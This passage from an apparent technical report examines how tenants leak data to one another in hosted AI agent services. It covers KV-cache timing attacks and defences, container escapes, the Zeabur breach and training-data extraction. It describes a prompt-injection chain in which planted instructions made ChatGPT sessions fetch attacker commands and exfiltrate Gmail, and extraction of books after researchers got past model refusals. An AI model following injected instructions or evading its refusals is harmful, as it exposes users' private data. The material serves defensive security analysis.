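OpenAI now states that organisations do not share caches and that its systems cannot reuse cached results across regional processing boundaries. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also rules out sharing between organisations. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the boundary to the workspace, a subdivision that a customer can create within its organisation. The change covers Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's own service. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which also sell access to Anthropic's models, the boundary is still the organisation.

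Independent tests support the claim that organisations don't share caches. In November and December 2025, Fahey (*CacheProbe*, 2026) connected directly to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts. Fireworks had been one of the seven providers with a global cache in the Stanford audit. Fahey tested one model at each company, so the result doesn't cover their other models.

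OpenAI and Anthropic report in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, since the price depends on it. A user who can see these counts can check whether anyone else sharing the cache has submitted a given text, without measuring response times. This is usually a minor risk among colleagues, but a more serious one if the users work for competing companies.

### Salts, selective sharing and delays

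A provider that runs its own model can separate tenants by adding a salt, an extra value for each tenant, to the first hash. The label of the first block becomes h₀ = H(s, B₀), where s is the salt. Every later label depends on h₀, so two tenants with different salts never have a matching block, even when they send identical text. vLLM supports this. (A salt can't protect a cache of finished answers that matches by similarity, because it doesn't make two questions less alike.)

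Addagada's proposed system, KVGov, takes about a microsecond to calculate each salt from the customer's identity and a secret held by the server. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, where it reduced the success rate of three published attacks to zero. That result follows from the design, since labels that never match can't produce a cache hit. It doesn't show how well a real service would assign the salts.

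Salting prevents tenants from reusing each other's cached work. If Replywell ran its own model and gave 4,000 tenants the same 2,000-token opening, the server would have to process it separately for each one. A provider can avoid most of this repetition by adding the salt after the common opening. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved by caching when 2,000 tokens are common to all customers and 119 are private. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests and calculated that splitting the cache after the public text raised costs by 1.7–2.5%.

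This works only if the opening is public. Addagada argues that salting a common opening protects nothing, because every customer sends it. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can still learn whether anyone is using a template. That reveals nothing if the template is Replywell's standard instructions, but it may matter if only three insurers use the template to investigate suspected fraud.

Other defences keep the shared cache and try to limit what it reveals. SafeKV keeps new blocks private until a detector judges that they contain nothing sensitive. According to the SafeKV team's figures, cited in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026), it stopped more than 94% of attacks on average and, on one large model, cut the added delay from about 50% to 12%. But when the detector misses a secret, other tenants can test for it,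 and when it flags harmless text, tenants lose the benefit of sharing that text.

CacheSolidarity records which tenant created each cache block. It lets another tenant reuse the block once, then marks it and cuts later matches short. This makes it difficult for an attacker to extend a guess step by step, but the first match is still fast.

Mirage delays replies when a user's behaviour looks suspicious. Its designers, Yan and Zhang (2026), reason that an attacker recovering a long secret must try many continuations of the same opening, so Mirage counts the new continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. In its main configuration, the first gets a reply at normal speed, but a second in quick succession triggers a delay. Mirage then holds back each reply until nearly all uncached replies would have arrived, and delays the rest of the text by the same amount so that the words don't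 arrive in a burst. The GPU, the processor that runs the model, does other work during the delay. Yan and Zhang report that Mirage reduced the success rates of three published recovery attacks to nearly that of guessing.

An attacker needs only one attempt to answer a membership question, and Mirage's main configuration does not delay that attempt. An operator can delay the first attempt as well, but this slows replies for honest users.

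### Where the saved time goes

All these delays are meant to make a cache hit look like a miss. Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that this is not enough, because a hit also speeds up the requests behind it.

Common serving programs run a model in steps, each with a maximum number of tokens. They normally take waiting requests in order and start each step as soon as the previous one ends. If a cache hit removes 1,024 tokens of work from the queue, every request behind it runs sooner. On an otherwise idle server, such a hit made each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, which was the full time saved.

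An attacker can therefore ignore the reply to the guess and time the replies to its own unrelated requests queued behind it. Those replies would still arrive sooner after a cache hit, even if the provider perfectly disguised the timing of the reply to the guess.

Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's one-shot advantage, which is the probability that the attacker says "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of saying so when it is not. An advantage of 0 means the attack reveals nothing, and 1 means it is always right. They replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service on a single vLLM server. At up to half of the server's capacity, one attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity, timing the reply to the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19, so a provider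 that disguises only that reply's timing leaves the stronger signal exposed.

They also tested a document-search agent with an index of 429 Wikipedia passages. An attacker who knew when the user had asked a question tried to identify which of four passages the agent had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, against 25% by chance. For Larkfield, the retrieved passage could reveal what a shopper was asking about, even if the passage was public. SafeKV's detector might clear such a passage for sharing because it contains nothing private.

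The other defences had similar gaps. The first match under CacheSolidarity gave an advantage of about 0.98, and its marks created a new leak of about the same size because they showed where another tenant's request had been. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which Addagada had tested, left Sun and Xiao's attacker with an advantage of more than 0.98 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on every reply, which would often add far more time than the cache saves. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but it delays only replies to suspicious requests and leaves the GPU free for other work, so requests waiting behind a hit should still finish early.

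The probability that a positive answer is correct also depends on how many of the texts an attacker tries are in the cache, so an advantage of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of positive answers are correct. Using cautious estimates of the attack's error rates, Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive answer has at least a 0.62 probability of being correct if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, and at least 0.14 if one in 1,000 is. The attack is therefore better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to searching a long list.

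### How much reuse a small leak allows

A provider might accept a small leak in return for faster replies. Sun and Xiao proved a limit on this tradeoff for customers within ordinary rate limits. Let ε be the largest one-shot advantage the provider allows, and let k be the number of other accounts that have sent a text Larkfield also uses. If we replace the text in those accounts' prompts with random text, one account at a time, each replacement can change the probability of anything Larkfield observes by at most ε, because a larger change would be a larger leak than the provider allows. After k replacements, Larkfield has nothing left to reuse from the other accounts, and the total change is at most kε.

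If Larkfield's reply times vary within a range of R, the other accounts' text can therefore reduce its average reply time by at most Rkε. With four other accounts (k = 4), a permitted advantage of ε = 0.01 and a range of R = 1,000 milliseconds, the reduction is at most 1,000 × 4 × 0.01 = 40 milliseconds. If the provider allows no leakage, the reduction is zero.

The provider could still save GPU time by skipping the repeated work and releasing each reply exactly when it would have come without sharing. But it doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a cache hit. In Sun and Xiao's example of a fully loaded server, these margins used up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

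A related bound limits an attacker who has a list of possible secrets. Suppose a prompt contains one of ten equally likely texts, which have the same length and differ in one segment that fills whole blocks. The one-shot advantage is 0.1. To compare two candidates, replace the differing segment of one with random text, then replace the random text with the other candidate's segment. Each replacement changes what the attacker sees by at most 0.1, so the total change, T, is at most 0.2. If p is the chance of guessing right without the cache, the chance with it is at most

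p + (1 − p)T = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

The attacker's chance rises from 10% to at most 28%. If the candidates differ in three segments, T can reach 0.6, which raises the limit to 64%. With the measured advantage of 0.98, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker's chance.

### Busy servers and multiple machines

Other customers' traffic makes reply times less predictable. Abu Bakar measured this on a vLLM server that was also serving real users. With no added load, the cached reply was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When two programs sent background requests, this fell to 63%, and the standardised difference between the times fell from 0.78 to 0.21. Adding more programs, up to eight, made no further statistically detectable difference.

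This is good evidence that an attacker who times the guess itself does worse on a busy server than tests on quiet servers suggest. Abu Bakar does not present load as a defence, and Sun and Xiao's results show why it would be a poor one. They obtained their 0.98 with other traffic on the server, by counting the steps in which the waiting requests finished. At three-quarters of capacity the advantage was between 0.66 and 0.98, and it fell partly because the server had already deleted the victim's text to make room. Load also limited PromptPeek, which according to Abu Bakar recovered shorter stretches of text once there were more than about 200 simultaneous users. But an attacker can wait for a quieter hour, and a provider that promises to keep cached text for longer removes some of this protection.

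Large services also spread requests over many machines, each of which may have its own cache. Sun and Xiao tested two ways of choosing a machine. Cache-affinity routing sends a request to the machine that already holds the longest matching text, while round-robin routing takes the machines in turn. For a 1,024-token text, at a quarter and half of capacity, they found:

| Arrangement | One-shot advantage |
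|---|---|
| One machine | 0.98–1.00 |
| Two machines, cache affinity | 0.87–0.88 |
| Four machines, cache affinity | 0.60–0.71 |
| Two machines, round robin | 0.45 |
| Four machines, round robin | 0.02–0.11 |
| Four machines, round robin, one attempt per machine | 0.34–0.41 |

Round-robin routing across four machines almost defeats a single attack attempt, but honest customers then seldom get cache hits on their own text, so providers have a strong reason to avoid it. OpenAI, for example, uses a prompt's opening tokens to help choose the machine, so that similar prompts go to the same one.

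Hardware can also affect the advantage. On a newer GPU with a larger step size, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45, although texts of 4,096 tokens or more still gave 0.75 to 0.93. Sun and Xiao did not test commercial services, whose step sizes and routing are unknown, so the success rate against a real provider could be much lower than 0.98. But providers choose these settings for speed and cost, and an upgrade could make the leak easier to exploit without anyone noticing.

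### One account for all of a vendor's customers

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their customers' caches separate. Replywell is one of those customers, but its tenants, such as Larkfield and the travel agency, are not. If Replywell sends all its tenants' prompts through one account, the model company treats them as coming from a single organisation, so its cache isolation works as designed but doesn't separate the tenants from one another.

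Fahey measured this problem at OpenRouter, a gateway that gives its customers access to many companies' models through one account. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept separate caches for direct customers, but OpenRouter accounts shared them. At Groq, every test request read text that another account had cached, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when the OpenRouter accounts used their own credentials with the model companies. Fahey reported the problem in November 2025, and OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

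In a later, larger test, Sun and colleagues found cache sharing between OpenRouter accounts for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the traffic they considered. They also examined five open-source gateways that companies can run themselves, none of which gave each customer a separate credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one customer read from another's cache at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

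A finished agent product exposes less than a gateway such as OpenRouter, whose customers write the whole prompt and can see how many tokens came from the cache. Replywell's tenants control only part of the prompt, and Replywell need not show them the token counts. Time spent on tools and database searches also hides some of the difference in reply times. But a rival could open a Replywell account, set up an agent with what it believes are Larkfield's instructions, and see whether the agent starts replying unusually fast. Agent prompts are usually long enough for a cache to store. Sun and colleagues checked 17 public prompt openings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all exceeded the common minimum of 1,024 tokens before any private text began.

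Giving each tenant a separate Anthropic workspace would keep their caches apart, but Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, according to Sun and colleagues. With 4,000 tenants, at least one workspace would have to hold 40 or more. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, workspaces don't separate caches. Larkfield could open its own account with the model company and give Replywell the credential, but many small tenants would not want the extra work.

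OpenAI provides a setting called prompt_cache_key for this situation. In tests that ended in December 2025, Fahey regarded it as only a hint about which machine to use, not a guarantee of separation. But according to OpenAI's current documentation, using a different key for each customer keeps their cache use separate and "helps prevent cache-hit probing across customers". This is a weaker assurance than the company's statement that organisations do not share caches.

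Replywell can also separate tenants by starting each tenant's prompts with a random value unique to that tenant. The first blocks will then differ between tenants, so no later blocks will match. This has the same effect as a salt and works with any model company. It also has the same drawback, because tenants can no longer share a cached copy of Replywell's common instructions.

Whichever method Replywell chooses, Replywell must take the value from the tenant's signed identity and apply it to every request. Sun and colleagues found that when one gateway passed requests through another, the inner gateway could overwrite the customer's identity and undo the outer gateway's cache separation. The same could happen if Replywell switches to a backup model provider during an outage and leaves out the tenant's value, so a test with two tenants should include the backup route.

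## Sandboxes and internal services that customers share

A sandbox is meant to run programs that the provider has never read. The code that calculates Larkfield's refund may share a physical computer with code from an attacker who signed up that morning. By contrast, a rival that shares a model cache with Larkfield can time replies but can't run programs on the model company's servers.

### What separates one tenant's code from another's

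The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to memory, files and network connections. The simplest way to separate two tenants is to run their code as different processes, which are running programs with separate memory. The kernel checks permissions whenever a process opens a file. This separation relies on the kernel having no exploitable flaw and on an administrator having set every permission correctly.

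A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. Larkfield's code can't open the travel agency's files because those files don't appear in Larkfield's container. This protection depends less on an administrator setting permissions carefully, but it still depends on a sound kernel. Broadcom's *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* explains that a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. Every tenant on the machine therefore depends on the same kernel.

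A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only one tenant's virtual machine and must still break through the hypervisor to reach the others. This protection depends on the hypervisor and the processor being sound. Firecracker, AWS's open-source software for running such machines, typically adds only about 125 milliseconds to a program's start time, according to *copy.fail*, a blog post by the engineer obormot. Google's gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles them in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Some software doesn't work under gVisor.

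With dedicated hardware, each tenant has a whole physical computer, so a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor no longer exposes it to other tenants. The tenant still has to trust the provider's management systems, which can usually reach every machine the provider runs. Dedicated hardware is also hard to justify for a support agent because of the idle capacity.

### A flaw in the shared kernel

On 29 April 2026 the security firm Xint disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel. Xint's *Copy Fail* states that the flaw affects essentially every mainstream version of Linux built since 2017, and that the firm's automated code scanner found it in about an hour. The page lists agent sandboxes among the systems that operators should patch first.

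The faulty part of the kernel performs encryption for ordinary programs. A program with no special rights could use it to change, four bytes at a time, the page cache, which holds in-memory copies of files the kernel has recently read. The files on disk did not change.

In Xint's follow-up article, *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) explains why this matters for containers. Engineers build a container's file system in layers, for example a basic Linux system, then Python, then the tenant's own program. If two containers on a machine use the same Python layer, the kernel can keep one copy of its files in memory for both. This is normally harmless because the system makes a private copy before a container changes a shared file. The flaw bypassed that step, so a change from one container appeared in every other container that read the file.

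If Replywell had picked a cheaper sandbox company that runs all its tenants' code in containers with a shared Python layer, an attacker with a trial account could have altered a Python file in memory. The next time Larkfield's sandbox loaded that file, it would have run the attacker's changes with access to any order data in the sandbox. A disk scan would not have detected the changes because they existed only in memory.

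The attacker would first have needed a sandbox on the same physical computer as Larkfield's. If the company has 200 computers and places each sandbox at random, the chance of sharing Larkfield's computer at least once is 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. This is a weak obstacle because sandboxes for agents are cheap and last only minutes, which makes repeated attempts easy.

### Whether code could leave its container

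Operators disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *SPM-2026-001 Performance Degradation During Copy.fail Mitigation* (2026), from the French hosting company Scalingo, describes a way to gain full administrative rights within a container but says no way out of the container was known at the time. *Flashbox Incident Report* (2026), from Flashbots, which hosts cryptocurrency trading programs, calls the same flaw effectively a container escape with full system access. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists it as a privilege escalation, the general term for gaining unauthorised rights, and doesn't mention container escape. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warns that it could lead to an escape.

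Daytona, which rents out sandboxes for agents, tested its own systems and reported in its *Security Update* (2026) that code in a sandbox could alter cached files that other tenants on the same machine might read. It did not observe code escaping from a sandbox to the machine itself.

Some of the disagreement came from timing. Scalingo was describing what people knew on 30 April. On 19 May, Im published a demonstration in which code in an unprivileged container gained full control of its host machine on AWS's service for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. obormot had already described a different route on Talos Linux, a version of Linux stripped down for security. Both escapes required a program with high privileges to run a file that the attacker had altered. Whether they worked therefore depended on what else was on the machine, and an operator who found no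 escape in one setup could be right about that setup.

Even Daytona's narrower finding would have been serious for Larkfield, because an attacker who can alter the files that Larkfield's sandbox runs does not need to control the whole computer.

Daytona fixed all its affected machines within 12 hours of the disclosure. It stopped accepting new customers until the work was finished, so that nobody could open an account just to attack the others. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw on its systems. Scalingo disabled the faulty component on every machine by 1 p.m. on 30 April, but had also begun restarting its servers as a precaution. The restarts pushed too many containers onto the remaining machines, and some customers' applications became unavailable for part of the afternoon. That evening the company concluded that the restarts had been unnecessary.

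The US government's list of exploited flaws has included this one since 1 May, according to SecPod's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail* (2026). Patching removed it, but Google issued bulletins on 11 and 14 May about further kernel flaws that let code break out of containers. Google advises customers against relying on containers as a security boundary because such flaws are "very common". None of these flaws affected containers in GKE Sandbox, Google's service based on gVisor.

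Im likewise lists gVisor and virtual machines among the measures that stop Copy Fail, because neither shares the host's page cache with the tenant's code. This made the patch less urgent for some services. AWS scheduled the update to Fargate, which runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine, for 15 and 19 May, more than two weeks after the disclosure. Before then, an attacker on Fargate could have taken over the kernel of a virtual machine, but only one that held the attacker's own containers and no one else's.

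Virtual machines have flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one in Firecracker that might have let an attacker with full control of a virtual machine run code on the host. Exploiting it required an optional feature and other conditions, such as a custom kernel, and it affected no AWS service. Firecracker has a companion program, the jailer, as a second barrier against an attacker who escapes the virtual machine, but AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer as well. Google Cloud has also warned that a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker depends on, could let code escape from a virtual machine, though Google had not seen anyone exploit it. The argument for virtual machines is that an attacker needs a rarer kind of flaw to escape, and often more than one.

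### ChatGPT's shared package service

Sandboxes usually need to contact a few services to download software packages, send logs, and call tools through a proxy. If two tenants' sandboxes can both reach a service, and one can write something there that the other can read, the service connects them. Isolating the code more strongly doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't control which services the code may contact.

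Check Point, a security company, found a connection of this kind in ChatGPT in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which OpenAI had blocked from contacting each other or the internet directly. Because code often needs extra packages, OpenAI let every container reach an internal package store, a copy of the commercial product JFrog Artifactory. The store allowed short text labels on packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's finding that a label written from one account's container was readable from another's moments later. Researchers could split longer data across several labels and reassemble it in the other container.

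The containers did not need to write labels to install packages. But the credentials OpenAI had placed in them allowed them to, according to *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, a report by the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it.

The attack needed prompt injection as well as the labels, because the victim's own session had to collect an instruction from the package store and leave the result there. An attacker could not simply choose an account and read its data. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant the first instruction. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else had configured, with the instruction hidden in its settings.

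Once the instruction was in place, the victim only needed to send an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, but also fetched the attacker's command from the package store, carried it out and put the result back there. In Check Point's demonstration, the result was email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" note beside the reply, according to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*. A victim who had connected no outside services would have lost less, but the conversation would still have been exposed.

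Check Point reported the problem, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package store involved. The path no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. The technical explanation comes from Check Point, not from OpenAI.

Putting each session in a virtual machine would not have prevented this, because a session with the same network access and credentials could still have written the same labels. A read-only credential, a separate store for each tenant, or a gateway that passed on only package files would have closed the channel.

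Weaker channels are harder to remove, since almost any shared service has some state that one user can change and another can observe. A package store that caches downloads could leak information through timing, as a KV cache does. A talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) described sending signals through a shared package manager's limit on login attempts, which applied to all users collectively. Such a channel is likely to be slow, but it could still leak something as short as a password.

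In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had already described a hidden path through which the same sandbox leaked data to the public internet. For Replywell, the practical response is to list everything a sandbox can contact and extend the two-tenant test, with its planted phrase, to each item.

### The Zeabur breach

Check Point's attack was a demonstration, but Zeabur, a platform where customers deploy and run their own applications, suffered a real one on 27 August 2026. The attacker used a shared internal service to get from one customer's chat application to a database of other customers' passwords and keys. The company's report, *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026), traces the attack across four boundaries.

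The first was the application, an open-source chat program called NextChat that a customer had deployed and left open to the public. Its MCP functions didn't properly check who was allowed to use them, and the attacker exploited this to run code inside the program's container. A proper authorisation check in NextChat would have stopped the attack. But a platform that runs thousands of programs it didn't write has to expect that some will be vulnerable, and Zeabur accepts that it was responsible for limiting the damage.

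The second boundary was the network of the shared cluster, a group of machines that ran many customers' containers. The network let the attacker connect to other projects and to some of Zeabur's own systems, so the attacker didn't need a kernel flaw to get out of the container. One of these systems was the routing cache, which matched web addresses to customers' services. It also held old Zeabur API keys that never expired and had no limits on what they could do. The attacker tried them in bulk and found that one belonged to a team administrator. A network rule keeping customers' containers away from the routing cache would have stopped this. Keeping keys out of the cache would have worked almost as well, since a list of web addresses is of little use to an attacker. Zeabur has now separated the keys from the cache.

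The third boundary lay between Zeabur's platform and its cloud account. With the administrator's key, the attacker read the environment variables of an internal management service. Environment variables are settings given to a running program, and developers often use them to store passwords and keys. These included a key for the root user of Zeabur's AWS account, which can do anything in that account. The service didn't need that much access for its daily work. If Zeabur had given it a short-lived credential restricted to its own tasks, the attacker would not have gained control of the cloud account from it.

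The last boundary protected the production database, which ran at a different cloud company and had no public entry point. A scheduled job in the shared cluster could reach it over a private connection, because the job had to look up which services to clean up. The attacker used root access to take over the cluster in Tokyo, which gave them the job's connection and database password. The password allowed the job to read far more than it needed, including customers' environment variables. Limiting the job's database account to the records needed for cleanup would have protected those variables.

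Customers had stored API keys for AI services, cloud credentials, database passwords and signing keys in them. Lin gives no count of the customers affected. The attacker also created access keys for AI Hub, Zeabur's own AI service, but the company found no use of the keys and no charges.

Lin's timeline gives these times, all in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 02:34 | First confirmed unusual requests to Zeabur's API |
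| 02:36 | Attacker first uses the administrator's key |
| 03:53 | Attacker first reads a project's environment variables |
| 05:45 | Attacker signs in to AWS with the root key |
| 07:26 | Attacker gives a service account full control of the Tokyo cluster |
| 07:54 | First confirmed intrusion into the production database |
| 11:52 | Bulk reading of environment variables begins |
| 28 August, 02:34 | Zeabur receives its first report of API key abuse |
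| 08:53 | Zeabur sends affected users a first notice, which understates the scope |
| 17:03 | Zeabur sends a second notice |

Zeabur learned of the attack from a report of key abuse rather than its own monitoring, 24 hours after the first unusual request and almost 15 hours after the bulk reading started. The attacker may have been inside for longer, because the timeline doesn't include the time of the break-in at NextChat.

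An alarm on the root key would have gone off at 05:45, six hours before the bulk reading began, and could have changed the outcome. Companies seldom have a good reason to sign in as root, so false alarms should be rare.

The timeline also shows that some boundaries mattered more than others. The attacker was reading environment variables by 03:53 using only the administrator's key. Better controls at the third and fourth boundaries would have reduced the theft, but stopping the attacker at the second would have protected Zeabur's other customers entirely.

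Zeabur was already retiring both mechanisms that let the attacker in. It had stopped accepting new projects on shared clusters in March and new services in April, but the older NextChat service was still running and the old keys still worked. Systems in this state are easy to neglect because companies are reluctant to spend money on a product they are about to shut down.

Renting a dedicated server from Zeabur would not have kept a customer's keys out of this database, because Zeabur stored those servers' environment variables centrally too. Since the breach, it has offered to store them on the customer's own server, which is now the default for new services on dedicated servers. Daytona had limited a similar risk in advance. It says the credentials on a sandbox machine can manage only the sandboxes assigned to that machine and can't read tenants' data, so an attacker who took over one machine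 would not have found an administrator's key there.

### Teams inside one customer's project

With a tenant defined as one customer organisation, the Zeabur attack affected multiple tenants, because the attacker started in one customer's application and obtained other customers' keys. A flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX is harder to classify.

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbot agents for customer support. Developers can add their own Python code, called Code Blocks, to an agent. Google ran the Code Blocks of all the agents in a project (a subdivision of a customer's Google Cloud account) in one shared environment. *Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis, describes how code from one agent could overwrite the file that ran all the project's Code Blocks. An attacker could then read live conversations with the project's other agents that used Code Blocks,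 and make those agents send messages the attacker chose, such as a request to re-enter a password.

The attacker needed permission to edit one such agent, so the realistic culprits are a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). A company could grant this permission for a single agent, and might well have given it to a contractor working on a minor chatbot, but it gave much wider access than it appeared to.

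All the agents in a project normally belong to one customer. If a contractor working on a retailer's store-hours chatbot had used the flaw to read conversations with the retailer's payments chatbot, data would have crossed between teams, but not between tenants. Varonis tested the flaw only in its own Google Cloud environment and did not show access to another customer's data. It did find credentials for one of Google's service accounts in the shared environment, though the account had few privileges.

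The classification changes if the customer is itself a provider. Suppose Replywell had built its agents on Dialogflow CX and put Larkfield's and the travel agency's in the same project, giving each company permission to edit its own agent. Google would have had one tenant, Replywell, and no data would have left Replywell's project. But Larkfield would still have suffered a cross-tenant leak, because someone at the travel agency could have read its shoppers' conversations. Whether a leak is cross-tenant therefore depends on which provider's customers are counted as the tenants. The same is true when Replywell sends every tenant's prompts through one account at a model company. Replywell could have contained this flaw by giving each tenant a separate project.

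Some customers used a control that Google sells to stop data from leaving a chosen set of services. But the Code Blocks ran outside it, in a Google-managed environment with open internet access. Varonis sent data out from an agent that the control was supposed to protect.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google made a first fix in April 2026 and completed the work in June, and neither company knows of any attack that used the flaw. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) quotes Google as telling customers that "No customer action is required", but according to Varonis, both companies recommend that customers review past changes to their agents. Customers had nothing to install, but they might still want to know whether anyone had used the flaw before the fix. They may not be able to find out, because an attacker could have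 restored the original Code Block afterwards, and Google's logs show that an agent was updated but not exactly what changed.

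## What customers share when they use the same model

Larkfield's agent and the travel agency's agent send their prompts to the same language model, but this does not by itself let either company see the other's data. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. The weights do not change when the model answers Larkfield, so nothing from the exchange remains in the model. If an agent seems to remember an earlier conversation, the text came from a memory store, a cache or a log outside the model.

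Batching creates an exception. A server processes several customers' prompts together to keep its GPUs busy, and the calculations for one prompt should have no effect on the others. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues checked models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, and found more than 200 in which one prompt could affect another. The cause was dynamic quantization, which saves computation by rounding numbers on a scale chosen while the model runs. If the server picks one scale for the whole batch, an unusually large number in the travel agency's calculations changes the rounding in Larkfield's. The scan showed that information can cross between prompts by accident in these models, which is much weaker than showing that anyone could read a stranger's prompt.

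### Training, memorisation and extraction

Larkfield's data could reach the travel agency through the weights only if someone trained the model on the data, the model memorised it, and the travel agency found a prompt that made the model output it.

The main model companies' terms for business customers rule out training on customer data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that by default the company does not train on inputs or outputs from its API or its business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", but its *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Mode, which a customer can switch on to permit training.

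These promises cover Replywell's business account, but not a Larkfield employee's personal one. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, allow training unless the user opts out, and even then allow it for feedback and material flagged for safety review. The promises also bind the model company, not Replywell. If Replywell trains its own model on its tenants' support conversations, Larkfield has to rely on its contract with Replywell. With a hosted agent, customer data is more likely to get into a model through the vendor's training than through the model company's.

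A model memorises only some of the text it trains on. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, in which the weights hold a text in some form, from extraction, in which the model reproduces it. Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction. They normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a shorter match may be a coincidence.

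Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted biographies and other passages into training text a known number of times, from 1 to 256. For the same number of repeats, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion. Models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorised those that appeared only in the last quarter unusually well. Larger models memorised passages after fewer repeats.

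Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of text, should be riskier by these findings because the collection is small and comes last. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports a test in which researchers fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron, 14,500 of them ordinary and 2,000 containing phone numbers. When given the text before a phone number, the models completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers they had seen once, and 73.6% and 94.4% of those they had seen five times.

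*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports far less leakage from hospital records. The researchers trained models to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries, so people's names appeared in the input but not in the text the models learned to write. When the researchers gave one small model the text before a name, its most likely continuation contained the right name only once. When they also gave it the name's first letter, it was right 91 times, but it had been right 25 times before training on the records, presumably by guessing common names.

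The two studies' findings on repetition also differ. In the hospital records, the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Szep and colleagues suggest a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. That could also explain the high rates for emails, where the phone number was probably part of the text the models were learning to produce. If so, Replywell would take less risk by training a model to classify complaints than by training it to reproduce whole conversations. It could also use differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise. Differential privacy cut one measure of extraction from the hospital records by more than 60%, though it made training unstable.

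The travel agency would still have to get the data out. In the email test, the attacker already had all the text before the phone number. A real attacker would also need to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence scores helped, with a correct number scoring higher than a wrong one in about 91% of pairs. But a support agent normally shows its users only the reply, not the scores.

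The strongest evidence of extraction from commercial models concerns published books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models in August and September 2025 by giving them a book's opening and repeatedly asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word after the researchers got past its refusals. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4%, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. A famous novel probably appears in training data many times, in copies and quotations, whereas a Larkfield order should not appear there at all.

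A customer who can fine-tune a model may extract more than one who can only send prompts, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. Cooper says colleagues recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that it counted matches as short as five words, and that its prompts contained detailed summaries that may have given away the wording, but accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are genuine.

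Larkfield's data therefore seems unlikely to leak through a general-purpose model as long as the model companies keep to their terms, but a leak is a realistic risk if Replywell has fine-tuned the model on its tenants' conversations.

### Adapters for individual tenants

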